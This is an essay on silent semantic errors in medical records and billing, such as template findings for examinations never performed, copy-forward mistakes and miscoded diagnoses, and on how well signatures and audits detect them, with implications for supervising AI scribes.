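# Silent errors in medical records and billing before language models, and what they imply for supervising AI record-keeping

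## How a medical visit becomes a note, a code and a bill

Medical records and bills contain entries that look right but are false. A note may describe an examination that never took place, or a billing code may stand for a disease the patient does not have. The software that stores these entries accepts them because it can check whether an entry has the proper form but not whether it is true. Researchers described such errors in 2004, nearly two decades before language models began to draft clinical notes. When a model drafts a note, the usual safeguard is a clinician who reads and signs it. Clinicians also signed off on the older errors, so those errors offer some evidence of how well this safeguard works.

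Following a single case is the easiest way to see where such errors enter. The invented case here follows American rules because much of the research on these errors comes from the United States. Ruth Keller, who is 71 and has diabetes, has been coughing for a week and sees her regular doctor at a clinic. The doctor asks about the cough, listens to her chest, suspects pneumonia, orders a chest X-ray and prescribes an antibiotic. The visit lasts 22 minutes.

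### From the conversation to the payment

The doctor writes up the visit in an electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians write notes, place orders and read a patient's history. The form for the visit already contains template text, with prewritten findings such as "abdomen soft, no tenderness" that stay in the note unless she changes them. With another click she copies in Mrs. Keller's history and medication list from the last visit. PSNet's *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists both template text and copying among the hazards of these systems, since copying can spread outdated information and users may overlook a default value. If the doctor corrects the line about the lungs but overlooks the one about the abdomen, which she did not examine, she signs a note that contains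 a false finding.

Her two orders leave through the EHR's order-entry screen, one to radiology and the other to a pharmacy. Staff there can question an order that looks odd, but they have no reason to question one that looks normal. In a case that PSNet published, a new trainee picked "CT Abdomen and Pelvis with contrast" from a long list and ordered the contrast drink separately, because she assumed she had to. That option already included the drink and an injection of contrast into a vein. The patient got both the drink and the injection, and the team found out the next day from the images. In another PSNet case, a pharmacist saw that an antibiotic for an elderly patient with a bile-duct infection was due at midnight. The pharmacist thought four hours was too long to wait and typed in "9:00 PM", but the computer stored 9:00 PM on the following day. The pharmacist did not notice, and nurses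 on two successive shifts did not ask why a seriously ill patient was getting no antibiotics.

Next the doctor or a professional coder turns the note into codes. Diagnosis codes come from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), of which American clinics use a national version, ICD-10-CM. The rules are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from CMS, which runs Medicare (the federal insurance program for older people), and NCHS, the federal center for health statistics. Under the outpatient rules, a coder may not code a diagnosis that the doctor only suspects, so Mrs. Keller's visit gets the code for an acute cough, R05.1, and no code for pneumonia. A doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to code it. The coder does not check the statement against clinical criteria, but should ask the doctor about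 any contradictions in the record.

Another code sets the price of the visit. In AAFP's *Time and medical decision making levels for E/M CPT codes*, a table from the American Academy of Family Physicians, 99213 covers a returning patient's visit that involves low-complexity decision making or takes at least 20 minutes. For new patients, the minimum times range from 15 minutes (99202) to 60 (99205). Mrs. Keller's visit took 22 minutes, so it is coded 99213. The false finding about her abdomen does not raise the bill, because the level of most visits has depended since 2023 on decision making or time and not on the extent of the examination, as CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026) explains. The extent of the examination did count under the older rules, so a padded examination could raise the bill in the years that many studies of padded notes cover.

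A billing specialist may then review the note before the clinic sends Medicare a claim, which contains the codes but not the note. Medicare's regional contractors use software to check the claim's codes against a file of valid diagnosis codes, which CMS has them replace every year. If the claim passes, the contractor pays. The contractor may also ask the clinic for the note, to check that the service was necessary and the clinic reported it correctly.

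Along the way, computer systems have to translate one another's codes. The clinic's EHR may have one identifier for Mrs. Keller's antibiotic and the pharmacy's system another. A mapping is the table or rule that turns a code in one system into its equivalent in the other. Mappings go out of date because the codes keep changing. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* counts 190 new diagnosis codes and 30 deleted ones in October 2026, bringing the total to 74,879. After each change, somebody has to update whatever refers to the old codes. CMS's *ICD-10 & Other Coding Revisions to National Coverage Determinations* (2026) makes these updates to the rules on what Medicare covers.

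Medicare pays hospitals differently. If the doctor had sent Mrs. Keller to a hospital, Medicare would have paid for the stay based on its diagnosis-related group, or DRG. According to CMS's *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, the group depends on the patient's diagnosis, procedures, complicating conditions, age, sex and discharge status, and each group has a payment weight. Sometimes a secondary diagnosis determines the group, so a single code, accurate or not, can change the payment for the whole stay. In CMS's *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS-DRGs)*, for example, acute leukemia as a secondary diagnosis, together with chemotherapy, helps define group 839.

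Several people and programs could catch a false entry somewhere on this route. They do not all see the same things.

| Check | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| The doctor, when signing | The draft note and a fresh memory of the visit |
| Pharmacist, radiology staff, nurses | The order, and sometimes the patient |
| Coder or billing specialist | The note |
| Claims software | The form and combination of the codes |
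| Medicare contractor's reviewer | The note and whatever else the clinic sends |
| The next clinician | The record, and the patient as she is by then |
| Mrs. Keller, if she reads her note | Her own memory of the visit |

Only the doctor and Mrs. Keller were in the room, so only they can compare the note with the visit.

Language models now do part of the work at most of these steps. An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 editorial, describes models as already built into the platforms that do this. *Novelty to necessity* describes models that condense long clinical notes into discharge summaries. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists chart summaries and support for medical coding among current uses. Models also answer messages patients send through a clinic's website. *Applications,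 Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a scoping review, found six studies of automatic replies to such messages and record inquiries, and two of models drafting text for a physician to review.

### What makes an error silent

The idea of silent errors predates these tools. In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Enrico Coiera wrote about "silent errors" that hospital information systems helped to cause. Ash described the paper's origins in Managed Care's *Can Computers 'Do No Harm'?*. At a conference in Germany with 500 participants, three people came to a session on how people and technology work together, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. All three had been watching clinicians use the new systems and had seen problems that nobody was writing about.

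They left out software bugs and hardware faults, which testing before launch could in theory deal with, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient information systems spawn surprising number medical errors* (2005). They sorted the rest into two classes. Errors in entering and retrieving information happen at the screen, for instance when a clinician has to switch between displays and loses the overview of the patient. Errors in communication and coordination happen between people, when staff treat an entry in the computer as if a colleague had read and understood it. The trainee's CT order was an entry error. The late antibiotic involved both classes, because the computer changed the time the pharmacist typed and two shifts of nurses then left the schedule unchanged. The paper is based on fieldwork, so it gives good evidence that such errors happen and of how they happen, but no basis for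 saying how often.

A silent semantic error, strictly defined, is a record entry that the system accepts as valid without raising an alarm, but whose meaning is false. The meaning of "false" depends on the entry's purpose. A finding is false if nobody found it. A diagnosis is false if it differs from what the clinician concluded. An order is false if it tells staff to do something the person ordering did not intend, and an identifier is false if it refers to a different drug, test or patient from the one the user meant.

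The definition of a silent error excludes crashes and rejected entries. If the clinic had sent the cough code as plain R05, the claim would have come back for somebody to fix, because R05 has subdivisions and CMS and NCHS treat a code without its full number of characters as invalid. But a claim with R05.1 for a patient who never coughed would go through, because the code itself is valid.

A wrong clinical judgment that is correctly recorded also falls outside it. If Mrs. Keller had pneumonia but the doctor decided she had bronchitis, a note and a code for bronchitis would accurately report the doctor's opinion. The mistake might harm her far more than a stray line about her abdomen, but the remedy would be better diagnosis, because checking the note against the visit would not reveal the mistake.

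Fraud requires intent, but the definition of a silent semantic error does not, so some fraudulent entries are silent semantic errors. A doctor who knowingly keeps a false finding to support a bill produces the same note as a doctor who overlooks it, and the next reader is equally misled. Fraud can also occur when the record is accurate, as with a kickback for an X-ray that the patient really had.

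Suppose a hospital admits Mrs. Keller for her suspected pneumonia, treats her and discharges her with "probable pneumonia" after an inconclusive X-ray. The clinic's coder had to code her cough, but for hospital stays, coders treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge "as if it existed", according to the guideline quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. The hospital's claim therefore carries an ordinary pneumonia code. If the suspicion arose from symptoms she had on arrival, CMS and NCHS also have the coder mark the pneumonia as present on admission. This rule applies only to the hospital's own bill, and the physicians who treated her there bill under the stricter rule the clinic used. Two correct claims for the same stay can thus differ on whether she had pneumonia.

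The hospital's code is misleading, but it is not a silent semantic error, because it is true under the rules for its use. On a hospital claim, it means pneumonia that was either established or still suspected at discharge. Anyone who takes it as proof of pneumonia may well be wrong, and the code itself does not show which of the two it means. ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems* stresses that the rule is intentional and leaves the coder no choice. The code becomes false when somebody moves it to a place where the hospital convention does not apply, for example when a clinic imports it into the patient's list of past illnesses as plain "pneumonia".

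ICD10monitor points out that the coding rules can conflict with payers' criteria, so an insurer's auditor might count a code as an error even though the guidelines required it.

### The detection fraction

The detection fraction of a check is the share of all errors present that the check finds. If a set of notes contains N errors and a reviewer finds k of them, the fraction is k/N. The reviewer's report gives k but not N. A reviewer who reports 20 errors has found 80 percent of the total if there were 25 and 5 percent if there were 400.

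Ash ran into this problem during site visits, and told Managed Care that at least once an hour clinicians would notice they had just entered an order on the wrong patient and start correcting it. Ash could only wonder how often they did it without noticing. Official knowledge of such problems has the same gap, because errors that no clinician notices don't get reported. According to *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology*, a scoping review, problems with health software come to light mainly through clinicians' reports, often well after the fact.

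A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. The total number of errors can be estimated from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. But the formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error has a fair chance of being found. The line about Mrs. Keller's abdomen has no such chance, because it is plausible and contradicts nothing else in her record. Ten reviewers could read the record and all miss the error, and the estimate would still be 25.

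Exposing that line requires source evidence, which shows what happened independently of the record being examined, such as a recording of the visit or an observer's notes. A researcher can then check the note statement by statement, mark what the evidence does not support, and get a figure for N. Only then can anyone work out what share a signature or an audit catches. Routine payment reviews rely on the medical record instead. *Evaluation and Management (E/M) Office or Other Outpatient Services Top Provider Questions*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian, quotes CMS as saying that its reviewers use the medical record to judge, among other things, whether the time documented in that record is accurate.

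Source evidence also has gaps. An audio recording would show that nobody mentioned Mrs. Keller's abdomen, but not whether the doctor examined it, because a doctor can press on an abdomen silently. Confirming whether the exam took place requires an observer or a camera in the room.

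## Templates and copied text that record things that did not happen

The line about Mrs. Keller's abdomen was in the form before she arrived, and the doctor left it there. Much of the text in a modern note is filled in without typing, and each method produces its own kind of false entry.

### How text gets into a note without typing

Template text can appear when a doctor opens a new note or types a short code that expands into a longer passage. The text may describe a whole normal examination, organ by organ. A doctor who examined the abdomen and found it normal leaves the line about it unchanged, but a doctor who never examined it may do the same, and the two notes will be identical.

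An automatic import copies content from elsewhere in the EHR, such as laboratory results, vital signs or the medication list, including any mistakes. If a patient has stopped taking a drug and nobody has updated the medication list, the new note shows the patient still taking it. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a man whose record contained his wife's cesarean section, hysterectomy and detailed gynecological history. She often came to the clinic with him, and a physician may have entered her history in his problem list and pulled it into later notes from there, or pasted it into one note and copied that note forward. The error remained for several years, until the man asked for his records before a move and a physician new to the practice looked through them.

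A copy-forward function reopens an earlier note under today's date. This is most useful on a hospital ward, where every patient needs a new note every day and much of yesterday's still applies. The doctor edits what has changed, and anything she overlooks is recorded as true today. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), recounts the case of a comatose patient whose notes listed him as "postoperative day 2" every day for five and a half weeks. A physician then began a conversation with the family by saying that the patient had recently had surgery.

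*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man with chest pain whose history listed "PE". The emergency physician took this to mean a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and ordered a CT scan to look for another. The patient said he had never had an embolism. Nearly a decade earlier, "PE" had stood for "physical examination", but somebody apparently pasted it under past illnesses and others copied it into later notes.

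Mixing old and new text can also produce a note that contradicts itself. If Mrs. Keller's doctor had typed that her right lung had crackles but left the template's "lungs clear" in place, a colleague or coder could at least see that something was wrong, though perhaps not which statement to believe.

Michael Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, measured how much text arrives by these routes. Their EHR logs the origin of every character, and they used those logs to analyze 23,630 hospital notes from eight months of 2016. Miller reports in *Copy, paste, repeat* that clinicians had typed 18 percent of the text in a typical note, copied 46 percent and imported 36 percent. *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, a conference abstract on the same number of notes, also gives 18 percent for typed text, but 50 percent for copied text and 33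 percent for imported text, and it counts template text as imported. The EHR hides the origin of the text by default, so readers of a note do not normally see it, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*.

Copied text has also become more common. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33 percent in notes from 2015 to 54 percent in those from 2020. Some of the duplicate text may be shared template wording, and duplicate text is often true, as when notes repeat a patient's penicillin allergy. To learn how much of a note is false, someone has to compare it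 with what happened.

### What observers saw in two emergency departments

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) placed observers in the room with emergency medicine residents (licensed physicians still training in their specialty) at two teaching hospitals. The researchers told the residents that this was a time-and-motion study so that they would not write more careful notes than usual. Observers watched each of twelve residents with ten patients at each hospital. Three residents withdrew their data over privacy concerns when they learned the real purpose, which left nine residents and 180 encounters.

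The observers, ten trained undergraduates and two emergency physicians, followed the resident to the bedside and marked each step of the physical examination on a checklist, while two recorders captured the conversation. The two physicians did most of the comparing with the final note, and whoever extracted data from a note did not see the observations for that encounter.

The researchers tested the review of systems, which lists the patient's answers to questions about symptoms, grouped by body system, and the physical examination in each note. For the review of systems, they assigned symptoms in the residents' favor, counting as many systems as possible on the recordings and as few as possible in the notes. For the physical examination, they counted only findings that imply a visible action. They included "lungs clear to auscultation" because it takes a stethoscope, but excluded "respirations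 unlabored."

The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented symptom groups, or 38.5 percent. A typical note documented 14 groups, and a typical recording contained 5. This result depends a good deal on a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which appeared in more than half the notes. The researchers counted it as a claim to have asked about all 14 groups. When they counted only the groups that were listed individually, the confirmed share rose to 54.2 percent. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 documented body systems, or 53.2 percent.

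The unconfirmed examinations were not spread evenly. The researchers compared three regions of the body with three kinds of complaint:

| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat exams not confirmed | Heart and lung exams not confirmed | Abdominal or genitourinary exams not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
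| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Residents nearly always examined the part of the body that the patient complained about. The doubtful entries were mostly about other parts, which makes immediate harm less likely but the errors harder to notice. A later reader has little reason to question a normal throat exam in a patient with stomach pain. If that patient comes back with a throat tumor, readers may take the note as evidence that someone examined the throat, even if no one did.

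An unconfirmed examination may still have taken place. Observers without medical training could miss a maneuver that only a physician would recognize, and they missed anything that happened while they were away from the resident. An attending physician, the senior doctor who also signed the note, might have examined the patient separately. Pairs of observers agreed 96.8 percent of the time on the 53 patients they watched together, but both could have overlooked the same thing. Overlooked examinations would make the notes look less accurate than they were. However, residents may have examined patients more thoroughly than usual because they were being observed, which would make the notes look more accurate than they usually are.

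Nine residents from a single training program are also a weak basis for estimating a national rate, and Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effects of templates, copying and typing. I would take the finding as good evidence that signed notes can contain many examinations nobody performed, but I would not rely on it for the exact share.

The study also cannot show what fraction of doubtful findings physicians caught before signing. The researchers saw only the signed notes, not the drafts, so they know roughly how many doubtful findings remained but not how many the physicians had removed.

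### Errors in copied text

An audit of hospital notes at the US Veterans Administration, published in 2003, used only the written record. Two reviewers examined 1,891 notes from 60 randomly chosen charts. About 20 percent of the notes showed copying, and the copied notes averaged 1.01 errors each. According to Tsou and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of the copying involved substantial edits, and only 6 of the 372 copied notes were unchanged. The riskiest practice was copying another clinician's note and then editing it.

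Later reviews quote a different headline figure for this audit, but its own numbers show that most of the notes contained no input errors. Sixty percent of patients had at least one input error of any kind, and the average was 7.8 errors per patient, or about 468 errors among 60 patients. Even if each error were in a separate note, no more than a quarter of the 1,891 notes would contain one. Anyone who reports that most of the notes contained errors has misread the 60 percent, which is a share of patients.

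More recent counts are higher. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied an intensive care unit where copied text in residents' notes rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes from 2022 and found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86 percent of the notes had at least one. One note carried forward "no new imaging" from two days before, although the patient had been imaged twice in the past 24 hours. In another, the copied plan was to stop a heart drug that the team had since restarted. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a review from 2026, cites another hospital audit in which 58 percent of copied notes contained errors.

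These figures do not establish a trend because the studies measured different things. Most of the intensive care errors (61 percent) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. The 2003 audit covered other problems, including inconsistent text and misplaced insertions. Notes with more copied text did not contain more errors overall. Only outdated statements increased with the share of copied text, and the correlation was weak.

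The intensive care study also could not check whether doctors had performed the physical examinations they recorded. The physical examination contained copied text in 76 percent of the notes, and in 18 notes it consisted entirely of another author's words. Yet all 521 errors the reviewer found were in the treatment plan or the imaging section. The reviewer compared the notes with medication records, laboratory results, imaging reports, consultants' recommendations and orders, none of which can show whether a doctor examined a patient's legs that morning.

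### How much harm copying does

The PSNet article describes a 38-year-old man who came to the hospital confused after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examinations, each filled in from an earlier note, that included the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 6, an MRI showed a little blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck, without pressure on the cord. None of the progress notes mentioned it.

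The nurses, however, recorded that the man drew his legs away from a stimulus on day 7 but not on day 8. On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move either leg and that the team was aware. He did not have a second MRI until day 13. It showed a large hematoma, a collection of blood, pressing on his spinal cord. He had emergency surgery, but six months later he still had almost complete paralysis below the neck.

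The case does not establish that the copied text caused his paralysis. Scott MacDonald, who wrote the commentary, considers several explanations. The team may not have examined him, or may have known of the change and failed to record it. The nurse may have told a team that was not responsible for him, or told nobody. The copied examinations make it impossible to tell which of these happened, and they would have reassured anyone who read only the doctors' notes. Many doctors would have read only those. MacDonald cites a study in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20 percent of nurses' notes.

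Two very different figures circulate for how often copying contributes to harm, and both come from *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, by Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013). They reviewed records from two large health systems, mostly of patients who had come back or entered a hospital unexpectedly within 14 days of a primary care visit, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors. In 14 of these cases (7.4 percent), the practitioner had copied earlier notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in 5 of those 14 (35.7 percent).

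Copying contributed to 5 of the 190 diagnostic errors, or 2.6 percent. Tsou and colleagues give this figure, and the Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* repeats it. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, gives 5 out of 14, or 35.7 percent, but applies it to all 190 errors, which overstates the role of copying almost fourteenfold.

The estimate is still shaky. It rests on five cases, so chance alone would allow anything from about 1 to 6 percent. A single reviewer judged the contributing factors in each case from the record, which would not show that a plausible examination was false. The visits also date from 2006 and 2007, before much of the growth in copying. "Contributed to" is a weaker claim than "caused", and the Joint Commission's wording, that copying "led to" the errors, obscures the difference.

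Tsou and colleagues found only one other study that tied copying to patients' outcomes, in people with diabetes whose doctors had recorded advice on diet and exercise. When doctors wrote the advice afresh, more frequent counseling was associated with a much better chance of reaching the blood sugar target. When the text was copied, counseling was associated with no better chance than no counseling. Some of the copied counseling may never have taken place, or doctors who write fresh notes may also be more attentive in other ways. The result does not distinguish between these explanations.

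The remaining evidence is mainly individual cases. In one, an admission note said that a chemotherapy patient with a previous lung clot should receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but nobody ordered it. After he was transferred, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably assuming that he was getting the drug, and shortly after discharge he had another clot. Cases like this leave little doubt that copying can hurt people, but almost nothing is known about how often it does.

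### Why clinicians copy anyway

Clinicians have good reasons to copy text, despite the errors it can cause. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic center. All said that copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had copied, but they still valued it. One called it "a survival mechanism". They also pointed out that a pasted radiology report keeps the radiologist's exact words, while retyping or dictating it could introduce mistakes. In a survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 82 percent of physicians wanted copying to continue.

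Steinkamp and colleagues blame the format of the record. The software requires each clinician to write a separate document for every encounter, so a fact that stays true for years becomes hard to find unless someone copies it into the latest note. They warn that a ban on copying would scatter information across hundreds of documents. Grattan and colleagues mention earlier work in which a ban reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not lasted.

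How much time copying saves is unclear. MacDonald observes that reading a pasted block carefully may take longer than recording the current examination with other tools. If so, copying saves time partly because clinicians skip the reading that was supposed to make it safe. Payment rules that rewarded longer notes increased the temptation to copy.

The arguments for and against copying mostly concern different kinds of text. A copied laboratory value or operation date is as accurate as the original, and copying it avoids typing errors. But a record of an examination is true only if somebody performed the examination that day. Templates are less likely to record examinations that did not happen if the doctor inserts a short passage for each organ only after examining it, as MacDonald recommends, so that the entry for any organ the doctor skipped stays blank.

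### What the signature attests

Under the professional guidance that Tsou and colleagues collected, note authors must verify everything they copy, whatever its source, and Wang told Miller that physicians "are responsible for everything in the note". But in a survey of 143 dermatology residents, also in the review by Tsou and colleagues, 83 percent said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's history without confirming that it was accurate.

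Hirschtick thinks the meaning of a signature has changed. Doctors who signed a handwritten page had written every word on it, and by signing they in effect declared the contents accurate. A doctor who clicks to sign a page of pasted text seems to promise only that the pasting was accurate, and leaves the truth of the contents to unnamed earlier authors. This is one physician's impression, unsupported by measurements, and Hirschtick concedes that doctors were copying notes a century ago, but it fits what the clinicians in these studies did.

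An electronic signature therefore shows who accepted responsibility for a note and when, but not that the signer read each line or checked it against the patient. This is equally true when the unread line describes an examination that an AI scribe invented. A second signature may add little assurance. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, both the resident and the attending physician signed every final note, and either could have corrected the examination before signing.

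## Wrong diagnosis and procedure codes

After the doctor signs a note, a coder translates it into diagnosis and procedure codes. Even a careful coder will produce a false code from a false note, and coders also make their own mistakes. Researchers have measured coders' mistakes for decades, mostly by having a second person code the same record.

### From the note to the codes

Mrs. Keller's clinic visit needed a single diagnosis code, but hospital stays are harder to code. The hospital records in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) had an average of 14.5 diagnosis codes, compared with 2.3 for outpatient records.

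Coders should start by reading the whole chart. The *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), a check of Medicare hospital bills by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that some hospitals coded only from the face sheet, the front page on which the doctor lists the diagnoses. Any mistake on that page then went straight onto the bill. Coders could also misread a doctor's handwriting, for example by reading "empyema", a collection of pus around the lung, as "emphysema", a chronic lung disease.

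Next the coder decides on the principal diagnosis, which affects the payment more than anything else. The rules define it as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission, so it is not always the patient's most serious disease. A doctor might list acute pancreatitis for a patient who only had it in the past, even though the chart shows a normal blood test and no complaint of pain or order for painkillers. The coder is supposed to raise this with the doctor, but may lack the training to notice it, be afraid to challenge a doctor, or be under pressure to send the bill quickly.

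The coder then adds secondary conditions. The coder should look each one up in an index, confirm the code in the full list and follow the notes there, which may forbid a combination of codes or call for a more specific one. Experienced coders often skip the index and work from memory. Some rules depend on small details. If surgeons open a patient's abdomen to remove the gallbladder but stop because the heartbeat becomes irregular, the coder records an exploratory operation. If they cancel while the patient is still in the holding area, the coder records no procedure.

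The Inspector General's report gives an example in the older ICD-9 codes. A patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) enters the hospital for treatment of acute bronchitis.

| Version | First code | Second code | Payment group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Acute bronchitis (466.0) | COPD (496) | 96 | 0.7996 |
| Wrong order | COPD (496) | Acute bronchitis (466.0) | 88 | 1.0412 |
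| Wrong code | Chronic bronchitis (491.2) | COPD (496) | 88 | 1.0412 |

Every code in the table was valid, so a check for invalid codes would have flagged none of the three versions. At the 1985 average urban rate of $2,972 for a stay with a weight of 1, either mistake raises the payment from about $2,376 to $3,094.

In computer-assisted coding, a program reads the note and suggests codes, and a coder accepts, changes or ignores them. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a program that offers five to seven suggestions for each piece of text. It was trained on discharge summaries of Swedish patients with digestive diseases to suggest 415 codes, but about 80 percent of that material used only 20 percent of the codes. A program like this has few examples of the rarer codes to learn from, and a coder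 who relies on its list may not think of a code it leaves out.

### Coding the same record twice

To measure accuracy, researchers have a second coder work from the same record without seeing the original codes. For the 1988 report, the Inspector General drew 7,050 records from 239 hospitals, and clerks taped over the codes. Trained records technicians coded the charts again, and Medicare's software used the new codes to assign each one a payment group. If that group differed from the one Medicare had paid for, a physician who did not know the assigned codes reviewed the record. The coders had instructions to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgment, so the study counted only fairly clear errors. David Hsia, who worked on the study, also published the results with colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

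The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 1988.

| | 1985 study | 1988 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 7,050 | 2,451 |
| Wrong payment group | 20.8% | 14.7% |
| *Causes, as a share of these errors:* | | |
| Doctor named the wrong diagnosis or procedure | 48% | 63.2% |
| Diagnoses in the wrong order | 27% | 26.6% |
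| Coder chose the wrong code | 12% | 9.1% |
| Other | 13% | 1.4% |

Coding improved between the two studies, but by less than the table suggests. The 20.8 percent is weighted by the number of hospitals, so small hospitals, which made the most errors, count for more than their share of patients. The same report estimates that Medicare paid incorrectly for 1.5 million of 8.3 million stays, or about 18 percent. This figure is fairer to compare with the 14.7 percent, which comes from a random sample of bills.

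Both studies also leave out most coding mistakes, because they counted a record as wrong only if its payment group changed. In the follow-up, the reviewers made 1,352 further coding changes that had no effect on the group, nearly four for every record they counted as wrong. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, deleted secondary diagnoses from hospital records and ran the payment software again. They tested 20 codes, chosen because they often appear in expensive stays or account for a lot of money in total. For 14 of the 20, deleting the code never changed the American payment group. A payer that looks only at the group has no reason to notice such errors.

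Error rates in other countries can be higher. In Scandinavia, junior doctors often do the coding and medical secretaries check it. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Swedish finding that 22 percent of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. They also cite Norway's auditor general, who found errors in up to 40 percent of main diagnoses for lung disease, though only in a selected set of records.

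### When two coders disagree

In a recoding study, the second coder's codes count as correct, but two competent coders often choose different codes. Shing and colleagues compared the codes that two teams had assigned to the same 110 outpatient notes. They divided the number of codes the teams had in common by the number that either team used, and the average was 73 percent. This measure is strict when notes have few codes. If each coder assigns two codes and they agree on one, the score is 33 percent.

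Two clinical coders then judged whether the note could support each code. They rejected about 10 percent of one team's codes and 14 percent of the other's. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77 percent. Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to "coding style", each team's habits about what to code and in how much detail.

That conclusion is probably too generous to the coders. The auditors judged only the codes that each team had assigned, so they could not mark a code as missing. In one note, the teams chose different codes for the patient's constipation. One team also coded the patient's quadriplegia, while the other added an administrative code. The auditors found all four codes defensible, but leaving out quadriplegia could still be a mistake. Some of the differences that the study attributes to style may therefore be omissions.

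### What a second coder cannot see

Recoding compares the codes with the record, so its detection fraction is zero for false statements that the rest of the record does not contradict. One example is the man whose copied "PE" came to be recorded as a lung clot he had never had. A coder who gave him the code for a past embolism would have followed the notes correctly, and a second coder would have agreed.

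Reviewers could question the pancreatitis diagnosis only because the chart contained no sign of the disease. If a template had filled in "abdomen tender", the diagnosis would have looked better supported. The error rates from recoding studies therefore include mistakes made between the chart and the bill, but not false entries in the chart itself.

Burns and colleagues' *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012) covered 32 studies of routine British data. Some compared the data with patients' notes, and others with clinical registries, which are databases of patients with a particular disease or operation. A registry can expose an error that the notes and the codes share, unless its staff copied their information from those notes.

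### Why the totals can look right

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in total payments. The 1985 errors tended to favor the hospitals, but in the 1988 records 183 errors led to overpayment and 178 to underpayment. The net effect was $69.8 million out of $52 billion in Medicare payments, or about 0.1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed that one stay in seven was in the wrong payment group.

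Even low error rates can distort counts of patients with a rare disease. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease. If coders miss 10 percent of the real cases and wrongly give the code to 1 percent of everyone else, the database will show 90 true cases and 99 false ones, so the disease will look almost twice as common as it is.

Coding errors that cancel out across many records can still harm individual patients. If a clinic imports a hospital's mistaken code for chronic bronchitis, the patient's history now includes a disease she never had, and a later doctor might blame a new cough on it. The two Medicare studies compared codes and payments but did not follow patients, so they cannot show how often a wrong code led to worse care.

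The errors in the 1985 study came to light only after they had passed the doctor, the coder and Medicare's software, and Medicare had paid the bills. The patients went home between October 1984 and March 1985, but the Inspector General did not request their records until mid-1986. Reviewers found the errors because those records happened to be in the sample.

### Language models as coders

*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that language models in earlier benchmarks commonly got only 30 to 45 percent of codes exactly right and also invented codes. Newer systems can block invented codes. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues gave models tools for searching the official code books, and their software rejected any code the model had not found there. Claims software would catch an invented code anyway, but not a real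 code for the wrong condition.

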